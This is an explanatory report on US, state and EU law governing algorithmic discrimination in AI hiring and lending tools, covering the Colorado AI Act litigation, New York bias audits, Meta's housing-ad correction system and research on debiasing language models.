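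The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment limits when states can treat people differently because of race or sex. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) says Colorado violated the clause by requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and by exempting some discrimination intended to advance diversity. On the first point, the department argues in its complaint, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that deployers have to monitor their systems' results, which will inevitably differ between groups. It says fear of liability will push deployers to adjust the systems until the differences disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

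Suppose a hospital's model shortlists 30% of the women who apply and 20% of the men. The easiest way to avoid an investigation might be to add points to every man's score until the rates match. The hospital would then be treating applicants differently because of their sex, even if the original model had not.

That incentive is real, and the separate cut-offs that Rodolfa and colleagues tested in public programmes worked in much this way. But Colorado's definition covered unlawful differential treatment as well as impact, so the hospital could have exchanged one violation for another. Developers can also narrow a gap without using anyone's race or sex in the decision. The maker of the US health program did this by predicting a better measure of need. Its engineers had to compare results by race to find the problem, but they did not use race to decide any patient's case.

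The law also protected men and white people. Some of the models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black applicants. A developer that knew its hiring tool did this would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it. That duty is hard to reconcile with the department's claim that the law forced companies to adopt "woke DEI ideology".

The exemption for diversity is easier to challenge. It most naturally covers recruitment, because it refers to expanding a pool and not to choosing people from it. But a "participant pool" might include everyone admitted to a training programme, and the exemption could then cover an AI system that selected some of them by race. The exemption would not have made that selection legal, because the law did not affect claims under other civil-rights laws. Still, Colorado would have trouble explaining why it required care against some racial preferences and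 exempted others. Removing the exemption would have dealt with this objection and kept the duty of care.

### Answers from Colorado and civil-rights lawyers

Colorado had not filed an answer by November 16, according to the docket. Its leaders had been unenthusiastic about the law from the start. xAI quotes Weiser calling the bill "really problematic" in 2025. It also quotes Governor Jared Polis, who signed it with reservations because it regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent". Polis wrote that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, but disparate impact was part of US civil-rights law long before Colorado passed its law. xAI's complaint cites a pending federal lawsuit alleging that Workday's hiring software causes disparate impact.

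If the Justice Department is right that liability for disparate impact pushes companies to discriminate, its argument also threatens those older laws, because employers could respond to them by adjusting scores, with or without AI.

The state's best defence is that the law required only reasonable care, and only against discrimination that was already unlawful. Under a further clause, the law imposed no obligation that adversely affected anyone's freedom of speech. This clause is of limited help, because a company would not know in advance which obligations a court would excuse.

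Civil-rights lawyers have answered similar arguments in their comments on the FTC's proposed policy. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that rejecting a tenant because of race is an action, which the law can forbid. That argument applies equally to a model that rejects nurses. It is less persuasive for a chatbot's essay on racial justice, but such an essay isn't a decision about anyone's job or home.

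### Would a developer have to change a model's answers?

xAI claims that "every technique" for meeting the duty of care involves altering the training data, the model's internal structure or its fine-tuning. The complaint's own examples contradict this. One of them is changing the prompt, for which xAI cites Tamkin and colleagues, who largely removed the demographic differences in Claude 2's decisions by adding a line to the request. The model itself stayed the same. An employer could do likewise in its own hiring tool, and Grok would go on answering everyone else as before.

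Such instructions don't always work, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added realistic details about the employer. A company that relied on an instruction like this without testing it would not have been very careful, but it would at least have known of a precaution that doesn't change the model.

The law would have had little effect on the public version of Grok. xAI's consumer terms already forbid using it for "high-stakes automated decisions" about credit, jobs, housing and similar matters. A manager who pasted CVs into the app to reject applicants automatically would break those terms, and xAI could argue that this was not an intended or contracted use. The law would have had even less bearing on Grok's answers about gun control or climate change.

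xAI's terms for businesses do not expressly ban high-stakes decisions. The company says customers in health care and legal services use Grok to assist with decisions, and that it is gaining others in lending, insurance and housing. Here the duty would have applied. xAI could have restricted these uses by contract, as it does for consumers, though it would have lost sales. It could also have tested Grok for each use and told customers what it found.

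Testing and warnings might not always have been enough to comply with the law. Suppose xAI found that Grok scored the same nursing application half a point lower under a Black name, and that instructions didn't help. If xAI kept selling Grok for hiring, the attorney general could reasonably have argued that the company had to correct the scores or stop selling it for that use. The law might then have required a change to a model, as xAI says. But the correction would not suppress any truth, because the applications differed only in the name.

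Disparate impact is harder. A rule against long gaps in employment may turn away more women than men. If the job requires recent experience, the rule is probably lawful and the developer has nothing to fix. If it doesn't, the hospital can drop the rule without falsifying any fact about women's careers. But a cautious developer might not know how a court would rule, and might change more than the law required. The FTC shares this worry, which is the most plausible part of xAI's case.

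Critics have made the law sound stricter than it was. The executive order of December 2025, which xAI quotes, warned that AI models might produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups, but the law's definition covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. In the two free-speech counts of its complaint, xAI also doesn't identify any factual answer that the law would have forced Grok to get wrong.

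### What replaced it

Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on May 14. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Unlike the 2024 law, it doesn't mention algorithmic discrimination or reasonable care.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination laws apply |
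| Risk programmes and yearly assessments | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Developers' documents | Included tests for discrimination and steps to reduce it | Intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and risks, instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
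| Exemption for increasing diversity | Yes | No |

The new law applies when a system "materially influences" one of the listed decisions, for example by scoring or ranking people. Legal services are no longer on the list. Most of the law doesn't apply to hospitals as providers of health care, but it does apply when they hire.

Suppose a hospital rejects a job application from Daniel, a nurse, after a model ranks him near the bottom. The hospital must already have given notice that it uses such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the model played. Daniel can ask for the name, version and maker of the system and for the kinds of personal data it used. If his file lists two years' experience instead of twelve, he can have that corrected, but the law gives him no right to have the score corrected.

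He can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained for the job and have the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the model.

None of this would show Daniel whether the model marks down men. He sees only his own case, and finding a pattern requires comparing many applications or resubmitting one under another name. The 2024 law would have made developers document how they tested for discrimination. The new law requires them to disclose only the risks they know about, so a developer that never tests for bias may have none to report.

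The new law also partly addresses the FTC's complaint about secret corrections. It requires developers to notify deployers of any update likely to materially affect a system's outputs. That would seem to include debiasing that noticeably changed how a hiring model scored applicants, so the employer would at least know that the model had changed.

If Daniel thinks the hospital discriminated, he can sue under existing law, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. Under the new law, both the hospital and the developer may be liable, each according to its share of the fault. The developer is liable only if the hospital used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. Complying with the notice rules is not a defence. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) urges companies to review their contracts immediately, because the law voids clauses that protect a company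 from the cost of its own discrimination.

Companies therefore no longer face a separate Colorado standard for AI, and the legal test for a biased model is now the same as for a biased manager. They still have to work out when a disparate impact is justified, and they still have an incentive to even out results between groups, because the older laws also create one.

### The rules and the lawsuit now

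The new law requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on the explanations companies must give and on people's rights to correction and review. The rules may also clarify when a system materially influences a decision, which will determine how many tools the law covers. Draft rules came out in October 2026, and the public hearing was scheduled for October 26.

The lawsuit's schedule also depends on when the state adopts the final rules. On April 27, a magistrate judge granted a request to pause the case. The order requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement, within 28 days after the final rules are adopted. Until 14 days after the court decides that request, the attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs, under either the old law or its replacement. The order's wording does not limit this to violations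 by xAI.

The order postpones only the state's enforcement of the new law, not its start, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the lawsuit might delay the start. If Colorado adopted the rules on December 31, xAI would have until January 28 to file, and the court would then need time to decide. Companies would have to follow the law from January 1, but the attorney general could never pursue violations committed in the law's first weeks or months. People who suffer discrimination can still sue under the older laws, because the order restrains only the attorney general.

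As of November 16, the docket listed no injunction request and no amended complaint. xAI will probably have to rewrite much of its case, since the new law omits the definition, the duty of care and the diversity exemption it attacked. It could still object to the required documents as compelled speech, or to the law's reach beyond Colorado. The claim that the state is forcing it to redesign Grok will be much harder to make, because the new law doesn't require developers to reduce bias.

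## Which legal duties can be tested and met

Some lawyers and researchers think the law should judge each use of a model instead of the model. A model that writes stereotyped love stories about nurses may still rank nursing applications fairly. A model may also pass the published bias tests but rank applications unfairly once an employer adds its own instructions. Anthis and colleagues recommended testing particular uses because nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair. Legislators who accept this still have to decide who should do the testing and what the testers should have to show.

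*Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a developer could remove racial bias once, for every use. The researchers asked the chat version of Llama 3 8B how much to offer for various products. Some sellers had names that Americans associate with Black people, such as Jamal Washington, and others had names associated with white people, such as Hunter Becker. On ten products with large gaps, the model suggested offering sellers with names associated with Black people an average of 0.59 standard deviations less.

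The researchers then scored the model's neurons by how much each contributed to the answer. They switched off those that ranked in the top 40% for Black names but not in the top 35% for white names. When they tested this on the same question they had used to find the neurons, the gap almost vanished, reversing slightly to 0.07 standard deviations in the other direction. When they switched off only the neurons common to the other nine products, a gap of 0.20 remained. Switching off the neurons common to nine questions about services, leisure activities and finance left a gap of 0.37, nearly two thirds of the original gap.

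Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias in the model depends partly on context, so the law should put responsibility on deployers, who know how they are using the model. In Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models*, Nyarko adds that there are good reasons to hold developers accountable for some of the harm.

The experiment supports this conclusion only moderately, because it covered one small model and one family of techniques. The general correction also switched off fewer neurons than the specific ones, which may partly explain why it had less effect. Karvonen and Marks had more success with a different technique, since the race and gender directions they found in invented decisions also worked on real résumés.

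Deployers also often can't make the repair themselves. A hospital that rents a commercial model can test it on its own applications, rewrite the instructions or choose another model, but only the developer can switch off the model's neurons. It therefore seems sensible to ask deployers to test for bias and developers to help repair any that deployers find.

Companies that sell finished hiring tools fall between the two. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court refused to "draw an artificial distinction between software decision-makers and human decision-makers" and let applicants sue the software company as well as the employers who use its tools.

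*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, surveyed 75 American bills introduced between 2022 and 2024. The most common approach was to regulate a system's results. Other bills banned particular uses of AI, regulated the process (as Colorado's new law does), or restricted the data a system could use.

### Published ratios in New York

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a hospital's tool shortlists 45% of the women and 30% of the men, the ratio for men is 30/45, or 0.67. Federal agencies have customarily treated a ratio below 0.8, the "four-fifths" line, as evidence of disparate impact.

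But the city's law sets no passing mark, so the hospital can publish its 0.67 and keep using the tool. The calculation is simple enough that any employer with the right records can meet this duty, but meeting it doesn't show that the tool is fair.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. These low ratios always involved race, either alone or combined with sex. But 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most applicants.

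Missing data can change the ratio greatly. Suppose a tool shortlists 90 of 200 women (45%) and 40 of 100 men (40%), so the ratio of the men's rate to the women's is 0.89, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all men whom the tool rejected, the men's rate would be 40 out of 150 (27%) and the ratio 0.59. If they were all men whom it shortlisted, the ratio would be 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 under this kind of extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

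The rules also allow other weaknesses. An employer can publish an audit that uses mostly other companies' data. One auditor tested a tool on scores from a random-number generator. For tools that score candidates, the audit compares how many people in each group score above the median. That comparison is of little use for judging a hospital that interviews only the top 5%.

Enforcement has been weak. The city agency responsible reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors checking the same documents found at least 17 potential ones. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head had told the city council that her agency was not expert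 in AI or discrimination and had received few complaints. The agency has since agreed to most of the state auditors' recommendations.

### Intent in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". Under the act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove this intent.

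A company can easily meet this duty by not trying to discriminate, but tests of its model can't show whether the company tried. If a paired test found that a hospital's model gave Daniel a lower score than Danielle, the state would still have to prove from instructions, emails or design documents that somebody intended the difference. An employer that told a model to prefer women would be easy to catch, as would one that secretly added points to every man's score to even out the results. An employer that never tested its model would leave little evidence of its intent.

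A company that learned its tool marked men down and kept using it would be harder to judge. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* notes that under the Constitution, knowing about an unequal effect is not the same as intending it. A Texas court might still find intent if the tool was reacting to the names themselves.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law. A company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and it has a defence if it found the problem through its own testing. That gives companies a reason to test, even though the law doesn't require it. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix. Because companies can avoid a lawsuit by fixing the problem, courts may get few chances to explain what counts as intent.

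### Effects in Illinois

Illinois took nearly the opposite approach. Under its *Public Act 103-0804*, also in force since January 2026, an employer violates civil-rights law if it uses AI that "has the effect of" discriminating against a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The act covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal.

Current methods are much better suited to this duty. A hospital can compare selection rates and resubmit applications under different names. Justifying an unequal result is harder, because the hospital needs evidence that its criteria pick out better nurses, and the hiring experiments on language models didn't test this.

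The act also forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Anyone with access to a scoring formula can check whether it includes ZIP codes, and an employer can delete addresses from résumés before a language model reads them. But deleting addresses removes only one possible proxy. The models Karvonen and Marks tested also responded to applicants' colleges.

Illinois requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions, but it has not settled how. The state published draft rules in May 2026 and withdrew them within weeks. The duty still applies, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). Employers therefore have to give notice without knowing exactly what it should contain.

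### Training data in the European Union

Before a high-risk AI system, such as a hiring tool, makes any decisions, the EU's AI Act requires the company developing it to examine the training and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The company must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

A company that trained a scoring tool on 50,000 past applications could examine its data for bias fairly well by counting the people in each group and checking whether past managers had rated equally qualified men and women differently. A company that built its tool on someone else's language model could examine only the data it had added, because it would normally lack access to the pretraining text.

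Even a thorough examination of the data may not show how a model will behave. The example answers used to train OLMo 3 linked the tested occupations mostly with men, yet training on them made the model write more stories about women. The US health program gave biased results even though its spending records were accurate. Checking for bias therefore requires testing the finished system as well as examining the data.

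Nobody has enforced these duties yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

### Meta's housing advertisements

American authorities have already required one company to correct a biased algorithm and measured the results. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over how it chose which users saw housing ads. Its algorithms tended to show ads for homes in mostly Black areas to Black users, and ads for homes in mostly white areas to white users. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty, and to build a Variance Reduction System.

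The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For each group, it calculates the group's share of all ads recently shown to the eligible users, and the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but women get 60% of the views, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta uses the gender that users report and estimates the probability that they belong to each racial group from their surnames and ZIP codes.

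The system corrects the balance through the auctions that decide which ad a user sees. An ad's value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. With a bid of 10, a 5% chance and a quality score of 0.1, the value is 0.6, and the ad loses to a rival worth 0.65. If the system raises the bid to 12, the value becomes 0.7 and the ad wins. The predictions of who will respond do not need to change.

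In January 2023, Meta and the government agreed on the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit.

| Maximum variance | Ads shown at least 300 times | Ads shown at least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta paid and the government approved, found in its first report that Meta had exceeded every target. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own.

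Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) checked the system more independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought pairs of identical ads for things like hair products, golf and college courses, and declared one ad in each pair to be about housing, which switched the system on. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was mostly low even without the system.

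The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the corrected ads, which probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is. But that doesn't explain why ads as different as those for golf and hair products reached similar racial audiences, so the system does seem to reduce variance.

It also made the ads less effective. On average, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost per thousand people reached rose by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. Imana and colleagues report that a different method, splitting the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so the loss was avoidable.

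They also criticise the targets for counting views rather than people. Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, and the measured disparity would still be zero. The targets also give every ad equal weight, however often it is seen. If Meta left out the largest 19% of ads, as the 81% target for race would allow, about 79% of all views could go uncorrected. The researchers calculated the 79% figure from political ads, and they don't show that Meta left out the largest ads.

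Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where no agreed targets apply. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the hair-product ad's audience with no correction, 55% to 60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43% to 44% when they labelled it as a housing ad. The test covered only one ad, but it suggests that the binding targets strengthened the correction.

The Meta agreement set a duty that outsiders can test and a company can meet, because it specified a measure, a threshold and a reviewer. An employer could not copy the target unchanged, because everyone in an eligible audience has much the same claim to see an ad for a flat, whereas applicants for a nursing job differ in their qualifications.

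### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

In the US, job applicants can challenge a practice that produces such differences under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They must first show that the practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. An employer that shows this can still lose if the applicants show that it refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with less discriminatory effect.

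Suppose a hospital's tool gives a ratio of 0.67 for men, and a version that ignores gaps in employment gives 0.85. If both versions select nurses who do the job equally well, the hospital has little reason to keep the first one. The rejected men would have to prove only that the second version would meet the hospital's needs and disadvantage men less, not that it is free of bias.

This test suits software because engineers can compare many versions of a tool before anyone uses it. They can drop a criterion, predict a different outcome or switch to another model. The maker of the health program found a less discriminatory alternative by changing what the program predicted. Someone using a commercial language model could compare different instructions, or compare its answers with and without reasoning first. But some technical fixes are unlawful. Rodolfa and colleagues reduced gaps between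 groups, with almost no loss of accuracy, by giving them different cut-off scores. Title VII forbids this in hiring when the groups are races or sexes.

The timing of a change can also affect whether it is legal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of large racial disparities, and the Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who sued. The Court accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair before they give it. A hospital therefore takes less legal risk if it compares versions on past applications than if it discards a shortlist because of who is on it.

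Title VII doesn't specify how many versions an employer must try or how much accuracy it must give up. Applicants rarely have the software or data they would need to propose alternatives. Under a second Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, the employer will have to show that no less discriminatory practice would have served its needs. This duty takes effect in January 2027, according to Brightmine's *Illinois Passes Several New Employment Laws*. It is more demanding, but it falls on the party that can run the tests. Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026) reports that the law also covers lending.

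### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Illinois passed this law partly because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules against disparate impact. President Trump called for this in an April 2025 executive order. In June 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced that it would neither start nor continue lawsuits based on disparate impact. Barnes & Thornburg's *Disparate Impact, Divergent Paths* quotes the EEOC's view that intentional discrimination is "more egregious".

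Five days later, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's longstanding guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII" (quoted by FindLaw). The FTC gave up disparate-impact cases in August. It argued that such cases effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. This is also the federal government's main complaint about Colorado's original law.

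The Education Department will now treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the health department has also dropped disparate impact as a test of discrimination. The health program that favoured white patients did not use race, and nobody seems to have intended the result, so a rule against intentional discrimination would probably not have covered it.

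The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed or narrowed three longstanding lending protections. Two civil-rights and community groups sued over this on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

None of this changes Title VII. The law firm Ogletree notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its disparate-impact rules. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). An employer that stopped testing its hiring model because the EEOC had lost interest in enforcing these rules would be taking a considerable legal risk.

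The retreat may still make discrimination harder to detect. The EEOC has proposed to stop collecting companies' annual reports on the race and sex of their workers. New York's audits use the same categories as these reports. A rejected nurse who suspects a model is biased needs figures on the other applicants. Federal investigators can demand such records before a lawsuit, but without their help the nurse may have to sue first and then ask a judge to order the employer to hand over the records.
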